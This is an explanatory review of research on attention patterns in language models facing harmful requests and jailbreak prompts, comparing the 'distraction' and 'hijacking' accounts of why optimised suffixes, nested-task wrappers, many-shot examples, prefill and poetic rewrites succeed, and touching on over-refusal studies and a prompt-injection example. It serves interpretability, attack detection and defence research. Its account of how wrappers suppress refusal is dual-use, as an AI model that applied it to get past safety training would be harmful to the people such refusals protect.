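# Attention patterns on harmful requests and jailbreak prompts: what they show about refusal and attack detection

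## How refusal, jailbreak prompts and attention scores work

Large language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train them further to make chat models, and part of this training teaches them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A *harmful request* is a plainly worded request that a safety-trained model should refuse. A *jailbreak prompt* combines a harmful request with added text, the *wrapper*, meant to make the model comply. A model can refuse a harmful request on its own but answer the same request inside a jailbreak prompt.

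Attention is the mechanism that moves information between tokens inside a language model. For each token, each of several hundred small units divides its attention among the earlier tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) can read the share each earlier token receives. Researchers compare these shares for a harmful request alone and for the same request inside a jailbreak prompt, hoping to learn what triggers refusal and to catch attacks before the model answers. These goals are separate, because a pattern may reliably indicate an attack without affecting whether the model refuses.

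### From the request to the first word of the answer

When a user sends a request such as "how do I do [forbidden thing]", the chat software surrounds it with *template tokens* before the model processes it. These fixed markers show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's turn begins. Several of them come after the request, directly before the answer.

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to each vector: the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a small network that works on each position separately. The vector at a given layer and position is called an *activation*. An activation can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so the activation at the last word of the request can reflect the whole request but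 nothing after it. The activation at the last template token can reflect the entire prompt, and the model uses it to compute the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

Those closing template tokens matter for refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, removed them without changing the request. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports evidence that the template tokens have a more specific role in refusal, beyond the possibility that a model behaves oddly without its usual formatting. Its experiments inserted the template tokens that open the model's turn into the middle of an answer. Activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content far better than activations at the last word of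 the answer or at an inserted line break.

The first few tokens of an answer largely determine whether a model refuses, at least in the models tested in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The chat version of Llama-2 7B began its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers started the base version's answers with a stock refusal phrase, the rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, even though the base version has had no safety training. When they started a safety-trained model's answers with the opening tokens of a harmful one, the rate rose from near zero to over 50%. This is a good reason to measure attention just before the answer starts, as most of the attention studies do.

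Attention measured at the end of the prompt cannot fully show whether a reasoning model will refuse, because the model makes part of that decision later, while writing its chain of thought. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five chains for each of 1,946 prompts in four open models, and five answers for each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less once the chain was fixed. For one prompt on a distilled Llama model, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. This case is extreme, because the researchers had picked such prompts for their varied outcomes.

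### Kinds of wrapper, and prompt injection

*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) divides a jailbreak prompt into the text before the request, the request itself and the text after it. Either of the outer parts may be empty. Role-play scenes and nested tasks usually surround the request. Long runs of examples, in which earlier turns of an apparent conversation show a model complying, come before it. An *optimised suffix* comes after it and consists of mostly unreadable tokens found by automated search. The standard method for producing one is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Much of the attention research uses GCG, partly because the request is easy to separate from the text added to it.

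Other attacks don't fit this scheme well. For example, Zhao and colleagues also tested persuasion, which rephrases the request itself. Because the prompt no longer contains the original wording, "attention on the harmful request" no longer has a clear meaning.

A *prompt injection* is a different attack from a jailbreak, although people often confuse the two. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise an email, and the email contains a line telling the model to forward the user's contacts to a stranger. The attacker is whoever wrote the email, and the injected instruction is meant to replace the task set by the user, who is the victim. It need not request anything that safety training covers, since forwarding contacts is ordinary when the user asks for it. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get past the model's training to refuse. An attention study of injection therefore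 tracks the weight on the user's original instruction, while a study of jailbreaks tracks the weight on the harmful request, and a result about one does not automatically apply to the other. However, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, use "adversarial injection" for a jailbreak wrapper, a handwritten suffix that orders the model to cooperate.

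### Inside an attention head

Each layer contains several *attention heads*, units that work in parallel and move information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced this design as part of the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A head computes three vectors from each token's activation: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query of the token being updated works like a search term, and the keys are like labels it can match. The value holds the content that the head passes on if the match is good.

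For each available token i the head takes the dot product of the query with that token's key and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length in numbers, which keeps the scores in a moderate range. The result is a score s_i. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The denominator sums over all the tokens the head can attend to. Each weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1.

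In a simplified example, a prompt has four tokens: a start marker, the request, the wrapper and a closing template token. The attention head is updating the closing token.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight if the wrapper scores 2.40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start marker | 1.79 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Request | 0.69 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Wrapper | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Closing template token | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

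In the last column, the wrapper's exponential rises from 1 to 11, which raises the total from 10 to 20. This halves the weight on the request, even though the request's key and score stay the same.

A long, inert text can draw as much weight from the request as one token that matches the query strongly. Without the wrapper, three tokens remain with a total of 9, and the request has a weight of 2/9, or 0.22. Adding eleven filler tokens that each score 0 brings the total back to 20 and the request's weight back to 0.10. Any claim that jailbreaks pull attention away from the request must account for prompt length, because a jailbreak prompt is nearly always longer than the request it contains.

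### Why the weight is only half of what moves

The start marker in the table takes most of the weight in the first case. That is common in real models, where researchers call a token that attracts much weight but carries little information an *attention sink*. How it can carry little becomes clear from what a head passes on. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the head's output as

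output = Σ_i a_i · f(x_i)

where x_i is the activation at token i and f(x_i) is its content after the head has transformed it. The weight scales the content, and if the content is tiny, a large weight moves almost nothing. Give the start marker a content vector of length 0.1, the request one of length 4 and the other two tokens length 1. With the first set of weights, the start marker contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the request 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The token with three times the weight supplies less than a tenth as much.

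Kobayashi and colleagues found this in BERT, an older language model that isn't built for chat. Its heads gave separator tokens very large weights but drew little from them, because separator tokens with larger weights tended to have shorter content. The rank correlation between weight and content length was −0.69 for separator tokens, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT doesn't refuse requests, so this isn't direct evidence about jailbreaks, but chat models use the same equation. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, use it to divide each head into two circuits. The query and key matrices determine where the weight goes, and the value and output matrices determine what the head takes from there. Ben-Tov and colleagues use the same product of weight and content to calculate their *dominance score*, the share of an attention layer's output that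 a stretch of text contributes.

The length of a head's contribution is also a crude measure, because two contributions of equal length can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long one can be unrelated to refusal. We can't tell whether a head helps the model refuse without knowing which direction in the activations is associated with refusal.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues proposed a simple way to find one in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, and record the activation at one layer and one position, typically a template token after the request. Average each set and subtract:

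r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Averaging removes most of the differences between requests within a set, and the subtraction removes what the two sets share. The result, r, is the *refusal direction*. Once r is scaled to length 1, its dot product with a new activation measures the strength of the refusal signal in that activation. Arditi and colleagues found that this direction could control refusal as well as track it in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it from the activations suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones.

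Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. Typical cosine similarities between them were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful and harmless prompts alike. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in reasoning models, removing the single refusal direction suppressed refusal less reliably and also damaged general ability. The single direction is best treated as a usable gauge of refusal in ordinary chat models,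 but not as a full account of how they refuse.

Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, which is the finding most relevant to attention. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations group mainly by whether the instruction is harmful, while at the last template token they group by whether the model refuses it. To test this separation, the researchers added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the instruction could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's reply from the correct "no" to "yes", while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "no". They also report that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place. If so, a model can comply with a request even when its activations contain information about the harm. The failure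 may occur later, as information passes from the request to the tokens that precede the answer.

### Ablation, knockout and patching

A difference in attention between refused and answered prompts is a correlation. To find causes, researchers intervene in a running model and see whether its behaviour changes. *Ablation* switches off a component, such as a head or a direction. Since damage to almost any part of a network may change its output somewhat, careful researchers also ablate randomly chosen components for comparison.

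*Knockout* is narrower. It blocks only the attention between two stretches of text, by setting the relevant scores to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so the blocked tokens get no weight and their share goes to the other tokens. In the four-token example, knocking out the wrapper returns the request's weight to 0.22, its value without any wrapper. In a real model the block has to cover many layers, and information may still pass through tokens in between. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreak prompts, blocked the path from the suffix to one later stretch of text at a time, in all layers, and counted how many attacks then failed.

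*Patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The same researchers paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same request, then copied the attention output at the closing template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. If the failed attack then works, the copied activations were enough to make it succeed. Knockout tests whether a path is necessary, while patching tests whether its contents are sufficient, so a path can pass one test and fail the other.

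### What a comparison has to hold fixed

A claim that the model pays less attention to the request needs to specify which token the heads were updating. Hu and colleagues use the last input token, where the model produces the first token of the answer. The choice can decide the result because an optimised suffix comes after the request and tokens cannot attend to later ones. At the last word of the request, every attention weight is therefore identical with and without the suffix, and a measurement there would show no effect even if the attack succeeded.

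Hu and colleagues add up the attention weights on all tokens of the request, which must be worded identically in both prompts. Because even meaningless filler dilutes those weights, the better baseline is a prompt of similar length with a meaningless wrapper. Hu and colleagues create one by replacing parts of the wrapper with a placeholder letter, while Ben-Tov and colleagues use suffixes of random characters or irrelevant prose.

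Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each token has 1,024 separate sets of attention weights. Hu and colleagues divide each head's weight on the request inside the jailbreak prompt by its weight on the request alone, then examine the distribution of these ratios. Ben-Tov and colleagues average their dominance score over the upper half of the layers. Averaging ratios can mislead, because heads that hardly attend to the request can dominate the mean. Suppose one head's weight on the request falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and another's rises from 0.001 to 0.003. The ratios are 0.5 and 3, and their mean of 1.75 suggests an increase, even though the total weight on the request has roughly halved. A median over many heads is safer, but it counts heads that are irrelevant to refusal and heads that matter equally.

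Finally, a study has to account for whether each attack succeeded. Yin and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one. This left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3 out of about 10,000 attack samples, so their results describe the rare attacks that worked. Because every prompt with a wrapper succeeded and every prompt without one failed, these pairs can't show whether an attention pattern goes with compliance or merely with the extra text. Separating the two requires wrapped prompts that the model still refused.

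## The view that jailbreaks draw attention away from the harmful request

Several research groups explain jailbreaks as distraction. On this account, a safety-trained model refuses a harmful request because its attention heads pick up harmful words such as "bomb" and carry information about them to the closing template tokens, just before the answer. A jailbreak wrapper leaves those words in the prompt but draws attention to other text. Less information about the harm then reaches the template tokens, so the refusal signal there weakens and the model begins to comply.

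This view would explain how a model can refuse a request and then answer the same request, word for word, when a jailbreak adds text around it. It would also explain why wrappers as different as a role-play scene and a string of unreadable tokens can both work, since any added text can compete for attention. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal more than the harmfulness signal.

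Researchers can also test the account. If wrappers work by distraction, attention on the request should be lower in jailbreak prompts that succeed than in those the model still refuses. It should also fall as an attack gets stronger.

### Harmful words as triggers for refusal

Distraction can work only if refusal depends on particular parts of the prompt. Some evidence for this comes from over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request that sounds harmful. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reviews several benchmarks that provoke such refusals, along with earlier work that traces the refusals to "shortcut attention" on harmful words.

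*EVOREFUSE* (2025) estimated how much each word of a harmless request contributed to Llama-3.1 8B's refusal, and found that "dangerous" and "explode" contributed heavily. When the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones that kept the meaning, "recipe" and "cake" contributed most and the model answered. The scores came from gradients, which measure how much a small change to each word would alter the output, not from attention weights.

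A training experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect. The researchers trained five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests, with answers that mostly gave only reasons not to help. For each version they chose one word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot") and added an explicit refusal to the roughly 51 answers whose requests contained it. They tested every version on 250 harmless questions that sounded harmful, 50 for each word. Each version became less willing to answer the questions containing its word, but its behaviour on the others hardly changed.

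However, a model's refusal evidently depends on what the user requests as well as on alarming words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compares requests with and without such words from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A Qwen model refused all of them. A second model refused 66% of the requests with alarming words and 59% of those without, but only 12% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

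None of these three experiments measured attention weights. They show that a harmful word can trigger a refusal, but not whether the model would stop refusing if it attended to that word less.

### Attention on nouns and verbs

Pu, Li and colleagues (2024) say that their paper, *Feint and Attack*, is the first to directly compare attention with jailbreak success. They began with a few examples on Llama-2 7B. In a jailbreak prompt that failed, attention stayed on "make" and "bomb", while in one that worked, it had moved to harmless phrases such as "Enhance the Python code".

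To turn this impression into a number, they defined *attention on sensitive words*:

attention on sensitive words = (1/Z) Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{t,l,h} a_{t,l,h,i}

Here a_{t,l,h,i} is the weight that head h in layer l gives to prompt token i while the model generates output token t. S is the set of sensitive words, and Z normalizes the sum to an average weight over output tokens, layers, heads and words.

Pu and colleagues count all verbs and nouns as sensitive. Because S covers the whole jailbreak prompt, the sensitive words seem to include harmless ones from the wrapper, such as "enhance" and "code" in their example. If so, a shift in attention from "bomb" to "code" doesn't change the score, even though the score is meant to measure distraction.

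Their other measure, *attention entropy*, describes how widely a head spreads its attention over the prompt:

attention entropy = −(1/Z′) Σ_{t,l,h,i} a_{t,l,h,i} log a_{t,l,h,i}

Z′ is again a scaling factor. Entropy is 0 when a head puts all its weight on one token and highest when it spreads its weight evenly across all tokens. Pu and colleagues expect successful jailbreaks to have high entropy, and they also use the measure in an attack detector.

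A strong distraction can, however, leave the entropy low if it comes from a single token. In the earlier four-token example, raising the wrapper's score to 2.40 halved the request's weight from 0.20 to 0.10. The entropy of that single set of weights hardly changes, from 1.09 to 1.07 (with natural logarithms and no scaling), because the attention has concentrated on a different token. When eleven filler tokens replace the wrapper, the request again has a weight of 0.10, but the entropy is 2.39.

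Pu and colleagues then compared five published attack methods on the 520 requests in AdvBench. Two of them, PAIR and TAP, have a second language model rewrite the prompt over several rounds. DeepInception, ReNeLLM and BaitAttack place the request inside harmless-looking tasks or scenes. The researchers scored success in two ways, by applying fixed matching rules to the answers and by having the language model GPT-4o judge them. The results for Llama-2 7B were as follows.

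| Attack method | Attention on sensitive words | Success, matching rules | Success, GPT-4o judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 0.0096 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| TAP | 0.0089 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| DeepInception | 0.0087 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.0070 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| BaitAttack | 0.0053 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Across the five methods, lower attention always goes with a higher attack success rate, an ordering that would occur by chance only once in 120 times. Their conference paper, *Feint and Attack* (2025), repeats the table and also concludes that prompts that divert attention from sensitive words are more likely to succeed.

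There are only five data points, though, and the changes in attention and success don't match in size. By the matching rules, success more than doubles between TAP and DeepInception, while attention falls by just 0.0002. Between DeepInception and BaitAttack, attention falls by another 0.0034, but success rises by only 0.03. Success jumps when the attacks switch from rewriting the prompt to nesting the request in another task, so the type of wrapper predicts the jump better than attention does.

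The GPT-4o judge's scores fit the distraction account better. The judge scored DeepInception at 0.28, compared with 0.69 under the matching rules, which suggests that many answers satisfied the rules without being harmful. With the judge's scores, the jump disappears and success rises more evenly as attention falls. I would trust these scores more than the matching rules, but they vary between comparisons. ReNeLLM's judged success on Llama-2 7B is 43% here, but 64.2% and 84.2% in the paper's later comparisons, which use a subset of AdvBench. The highest figure would put ReNeLLM well above BaitAttack, and success would no longer follow attention in perfect order. On Llama-2 13B, the judge also scored TAP slightly above DeepInception (0.29 against 0.27), although DeepInception had the lower attention.

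Even if the ranking of methods were stable, it would be weak evidence about why a particular prompt works. The five methods differ in wording, structure and length, and length alone can lower the score. The score also averages over every token of the answer, and a model that has begun to refuse will attend to different words from one that is writing out instructions. Some of the difference in scores may therefore result from the decision to comply rather than cause it.

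Pu and colleagues then built an attack that selects prompts by low attention on sensitive words and high entropy. By GPT-4o's scoring, it succeeded on 97.5% of requests for Llama-2 7B, compared with 65.4% for BaitAttack. This would be stronger evidence than a ranking if the selection were responsible, but they never ran the same attack without the attention scores. Removing the whole rewriting step cut success to zero, and removing the repeated attempts cut it to 43.9%, so rewriting and repeated attempts may account for most of the result.

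### Attention Slipping as an attack develops

Hu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by following a single attack from start to finish and measuring attention before the model has written anything. The ratio they compute for each head is the *attention rate*:

attention rate = p_a / p_b

Here p_a is the head's attention weight on the request inside the jailbreak prompt, and p_b is its weight on the request when the request is given alone, so a rate of 1 means that the wrapper did not change the head's attention to the request.

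Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and ran GCG, an automated search for optimised suffixes, on four open models: Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma2 9B. Each suffix had 60 tokens, and the search had 2,000 steps to improve it. The median attention rate in Gemma2 9B fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 during the search, and the rate also dropped markedly in the other three models. The researchers call this *Attention Slipping* and argue that it ultimately causes the jailbreak.

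The fixed suffix length makes this a much better comparison than the one between attack methods. The initial fall from 1 to 0.8 may be due only to the extra 60 tokens, but the further fall to 0.3 can't be, because the prompt didn't get longer. Something about the tokens the search selected draws attention away from the request.

It is less clear whether this is why the model complies. GCG searches for tokens that make a compliant answer more likely, so any internal quantity that changes during the search will appear to go with success. A bigger problem for the distraction account is that attention also fell in models that mostly kept refusing. In an undefended run with largely the same settings, the attack succeeded on 63% of requests for Qwen2.5 7B but only 11% for Llama-3.1 8B. Hu and colleagues describe Gemma2 9B as resistant too, with a consistently low success rate. So the model whose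 median attention rate fell by more than half seems to have refused most of the time.

Defenders of the account can reasonably reply that the median counts all heads equally, so in the failed attacks the few heads that matter for refusal might have kept their attention on the request while hundreds of others lost it. That would reconcile the account with the failed attacks, but only by changing the account, since total attention on the request would no longer be the right thing to measure.

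### Masking part of the wrapper

GCG naturally produces a series of prompts whose suffixes range from useless to effective. Other attacks often don't, so Hu and colleagues created a series by working backwards from a finished jailbreak prompt. They left the harmful request unchanged and replaced 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% or 0% of the wrapper's tokens, chosen at random, with the letter "x".

They applied this test to three types of attack on all four models, again with 100 requests. The attacks were GCG; AutoDAN, which evolves a readable text around the request; and many-shot prompts, which put examples of a compliant model before the request. Memory limits kept the many-shot prompts to eight examples each. At every level they measured the attention rates and the attack success rate, using a classifier to judge the answers.

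For all three attack types, as more of the original wrapper remained, the attack succeeded more often and attention on the request fell. This extends Attention Slipping beyond unreadable suffixes to ordinary prose and worked examples. It is also the best evidence that the distraction account applies generally, because the attacks have little else in common.

In this test, replacing words with "x" destroys the wrapper's meaning as well as reducing the attention it draws. A role-play scene full of gaps no longer describes a role, and an example full of gaps no longer shows a model complying. The wrapper might fail for that reason alone, while attention returns to the request because it is now the most readable text in the prompt. Hu and colleagues compare whole masking levels, so their results can't show whether the wrapper fails because of the lost meaning or the shift in attention, and testing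 more models or attacks wouldn't fix this. Comparing successful and failed prompts at the same masking level would separate the two explanations better.

The same difficulty affects Hu and colleagues' tests of two existing defences. SmoothLLM makes random changes to the characters of a prompt, and Token Highlighter shrinks the internal vectors of tokens that seem critical to the attack. When the researchers strengthened each defence against GCG, the attack succeeded less often and attention rates rose. But both defences damage the suffix, much as masking does. Their own defence, Attention Sharpening, allows a more direct test because it changes the attention and leaves the prompt intact.

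Two papers that present new attacks report similar shifts. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, describe attention moving from the question to a suffix of invisible characters. However, their score measures how erasing each token would change the model's preference for "Sure" over "Sorry", and they show only one example. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, compared 42 successful attempts with 58 failed ones on Qwen3-8B. The successful attempts had less attention on harmful words in the prompt but more on harmful words in the model's reasoning.

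### Poems and the harmful request

Research on literary jailbreaks, which restate a harmful request as a poem or a story, provides a much larger comparison of successful and failed prompts. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) took 1,197 harmful prose requests from a public safety benchmark and had a language model turn them into 1,200 poems. They gave both sets to Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off. Three other language models judged the answers, and people checked them. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the prose requests and 46.9% of the poems.

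Rewriting a request as a poem changes its wording, so the two versions share no identical stretch of text to compare. The researchers therefore labelled the tokens of each prompt by function. One label, *harmful payload*, marks the clause that tells the model to produce something harmful, whether in literal or figurative language. The other five labels cover figurative language, scene-setting, technical terms, function words and punctuation.

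They then recorded attention from the first 50 tokens of each answer back to the prompt. For each prompt token, they kept only the largest weight that any of a layer's 40 heads gave it. They averaged these weights within each of the six token groups, for three successive parts of the answer and four groups of layers, which produced 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 numbers for each prompt. They then trained simple classifiers to predict from these numbers whether the prompt was a poem and whether the answer was safe.

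The classifier recognised poems with 98.5% accuracy but was much less accurate at predicting safety. It was right for 67.3% of the prose requests, where guessing would give 50% because the researchers had balanced the two outcomes. It was right for 65.8% of the poems, where always answering "safe" would give 53%. More flexible classifiers did no better, so the gap is unlikely to be due to a complicated pattern in the same 72 numbers that the first classifier missed.

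Part of this fits the distraction account, which requires attention to the harmful content to be related to the outcome. In both formats, attention to the harmful payload carried the most weight in predicting whether the answer would be safe, and the early part of the answer was the most informative. But the relationship is weak, and most prompts that succeed look much like prompts that fail.

Comparing attention across types of prompt can mislead. Poems produce different attention patterns from prose and succeed more than four times as often. Pooling the two sets would therefore produce a strong link between attention and success, even though attention predicts success only modestly within either set. Pu and colleagues' ranking also compares different types of prompt, in this case five attack methods, and its perfect order could arise in the same way.

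Sorokoletova and colleagues also changed individual features of 30 pairs of poems and prose requests to see which ones affected safety. Removing rhyme from poems that had worked turned 5 of 30 into refusals. Adding rhyme to refused prose requests made 7 of 30 succeed, but in all seven the rhymes had required replacing harmful words with synonyms. The researchers then found that moving harmful vocabulary from the prose into the poems changed whether the model answered safely, while swapping fairly neutral words did not.

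These substitutions support the claim that harmful words trigger refusals. They also suggest that a poem can work without distracting the model, by removing the words that would have triggered a refusal. Distraction better describes jailbreaks that leave the request intact, such as those that add a GCG suffix, than jailbreaks that rewrite it.

The weak prediction of safety is limited evidence against the account, because it comes from one model and because keeping only the largest weight in each layer hides what the individual heads do. If one head still attends strongly to the harmful payload, the researchers' numbers will stay high even when several others no longer do. They infer that the computations behind safe answers probably don't take place mainly in attention, and point to the networks that process each position separately. Their data are equally compatible with safe answers depending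 heavily on a few heads that this method of averaging can't pick out.

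## The view that the wrapper takes over the last tokens before the answer

The classifiers trained on poems predicted refusal poorly from attention averaged over whole layers, but attention could still matter greatly at particular places in the prompt. Ben-Tov and colleagues argue that the template tokens just before the answer matter most. In their account, an optimised suffix succeeds by supplying much of the information that reaches those tokens, which they call *hijacking*, and the total attention on harmful words matters far less.

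The closing template tokens are a natural place to look. They are the same in every prompt, so any information they carry about a particular request has reached them through attention. Every token of the answer can attend to them. They are also the first tokens outside the suffix whose activations the suffix can change, since it can't affect activations at the request, which comes before it.

This account overlaps with the distraction account, because a suffix that gains attention at a template token takes it from other tokens, usually including the request. The two accounts disagree about why the model then complies. If it complies because it has lost information about harm, as the distraction account holds, any text that drew away the same amount of attention should work equally well. If it complies because of what the suffix itself contributes, two suffixes that take equal attention from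 the request can have very different effects.

### Blocking the path from the suffix

When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the path from the suffix to the closing template tokens in their 1,000 successful jailbreak prompts, nearly all the attacks failed. Every token of the answer could still attend directly to the suffix, but that was evidently not enough for most of the attacks to succeed.

Knockout results can mislead when the intervention damages the model, since an incoherent answer also counts as a failed attack. That risk seems small here. No tokens separate the suffix from the template tokens, so the block cuts off every route between them. The model's computation at the template tokens is then nearly the same as for the plain request, except that these tokens come later in the prompt. Since the model refuses the plain request, it should also refuse with the block in place.

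For the same reason, the knockout can't be used to distinguish between the two accounts. With the suffix blocked, the attack may fail because the template tokens no longer receive the suffix's content or because they receive more of the request's content. The knockout does show where the suffix has its effect.

The template tokens must pass on more than the choice of opening words, presumably because later tokens of the answer keep attending to them. When the researchers kept the block in place and forced the answer to begin affirmatively, most of the attacks still failed. If the suffix only had to secure an opening such as "Sure", the model would have carried on by itself and these attacks should have succeeded.

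This result need not conflict with Qi and colleagues' finding that the first few tokens of an answer largely determine whether a model refuses, because a forced opening doesn't always work in their experiments either. Together, the results suggest that an agreeable opening is enough for some requests, while for most of Ben-Tov and colleagues' attacks the suffix also had to influence the template tokens.

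Some jailbreaks can't work through the template tokens. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* examines the *prefill* attack, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. That text comes after the template tokens, so they can't attend to it. The model refused only 3% of the time under this attack. Blocking early attention from the answer to the supplied opening raised refusals to 24%, compared with 1% when a control knockout removed a matched amount of attention. Attention to the attacker's text matters here too, but it doesn't pass through the template tokens. Hijacking as Ben-Tov and colleagues describe it therefore applies to suffixes, and at most to wrappers that come before the template tokens.

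### Copying a successful attack into a failed one

The knockout shows that successful suffixes usually need the path to the template tokens. To test whether the information on that path is also enough to make an attack succeed, Ben-Tov and colleagues used their 300 pairs of attacks, each with one success and one failure. In each pair, they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one.

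Most of the failed attacks now succeeded, even though the prompt contained only the failed suffix and the answer's tokens could still attend to it. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, so an easier request can't explain the change. In most cases, the information the template tokens had received through attention was enough to turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

Patching needs its own controls. In one experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, copying in the whole activation at a single position restored refusal to 100% under the prefill attack, but so did copying in the average activation from harmless prompts. Disruption from the patching caused the refusals, so the first result is not evidence that the copied activation carried information about harm.

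Ben-Tov and colleagues' result is less exposed to this problem because their patch moves the model toward compliance. A disrupted model can easily fall back on refusing, but it is less likely to produce a coherent harmful answer by accident. Even so, the patch might work because the copied attention outputs carry something specific from the successful suffix, or only because they lack the refusal signal present in the failed run. Copying attention outputs from a harmless prompt would help separate these explanations. If that also made the model comply, the missing refusal signal would be the more likely cause.

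The attention output at a template token is a sum that includes contributions from the suffix, the request and the other template tokens. Copying the whole sum can't show which contribution was responsible, so the hijacking account also requires a way to separate them.

### The dominance score

The *dominance score* makes this division. Take one layer and one closing template token. For a stretch of text T, such as the suffix, first add up everything that the layer's heads bring to the template token from T:

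c_T = Σ_{j∈T} Σ_h a_{h,j} · f_h(x_j)

As before, a_{h,j} is head h's attention weight on token j, and f_h(x_j) is the content that the head takes from there. The result, c_T, is a vector, the contribution of T. The contributions of all the stretches in the prompt add up to y, the full output of the attention layer at the template token. The dominance score compares the two:

D_T = (c_T · y) / (y · y)

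The dot product in the numerator is large when the contribution is long and points the same way as the total. Dividing by the dot product of y with itself turns the scores into shares that sum to 1. A stretch whose contribution points against the total gets a negative score, and the other scores can then add up to more than 1.

Suppose a layer has a single head, each activation has only two numbers, and the template token draws content only from the request and the suffix. A start marker acts as an attention sink, receiving a quarter of the template token's attention but contributing no content.

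| Source | Attention weight | Content | Contribution | Dominance score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start marker | 0.25 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Request | 0.50 | (2, −2) | (1, −1) | 0.25 |
| Suffix | 0.25 | (12, 4) | (3, 1) | 0.75 |

The total output is (4, 0), and its dot product with itself is 16. The suffix's score is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.75, and the request's is (1 × 4 − 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.25. The suffix therefore contributes three times as much to the output as the request, even though the request has twice the attention weight. The attention rate, which Hu and colleagues use to measure distraction, would not show the suffix's larger contribution because it depends only on the weights.

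The dominance score also has a limitation: it measures how much a stretch contributes, but not whether the contribution affects refusal. Two suffixes can therefore dominate the template token almost equally when only one of them suppresses refusal. If the refusal direction in this example is (0, −1), the request pushes the template token one unit towards refusal and the suffix pushes it one unit back, leaving no refusal signal. A suffix that contributed (3, 0) instead would leave the full unit of refusal signal in place, yet its dominance score would be 12/17, or about 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the original suffix.

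### Optimised suffixes and handwritten ones

Ben-Tov and colleagues used the score to compare six kinds of suffix on 30 harmful requests. These included optimised suffixes, handwritten jailbreaks and meaningless text, such as random characters and irrelevant prose. In the upper half of the layers, optimised suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the template tokens as the other kinds did.

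The meaningless suffixes control for added length. Random characters and irrelevant prose score much lower, so the tokens that the search selects must have some property that ordinary added text lacks.

More surprisingly, handwritten jailbreaks also scored much lower. If jailbreaks generally worked by taking over the template tokens, effective handwritten ones should show this pattern too. Their lower scores suggest that the account describes optimised suffixes best.

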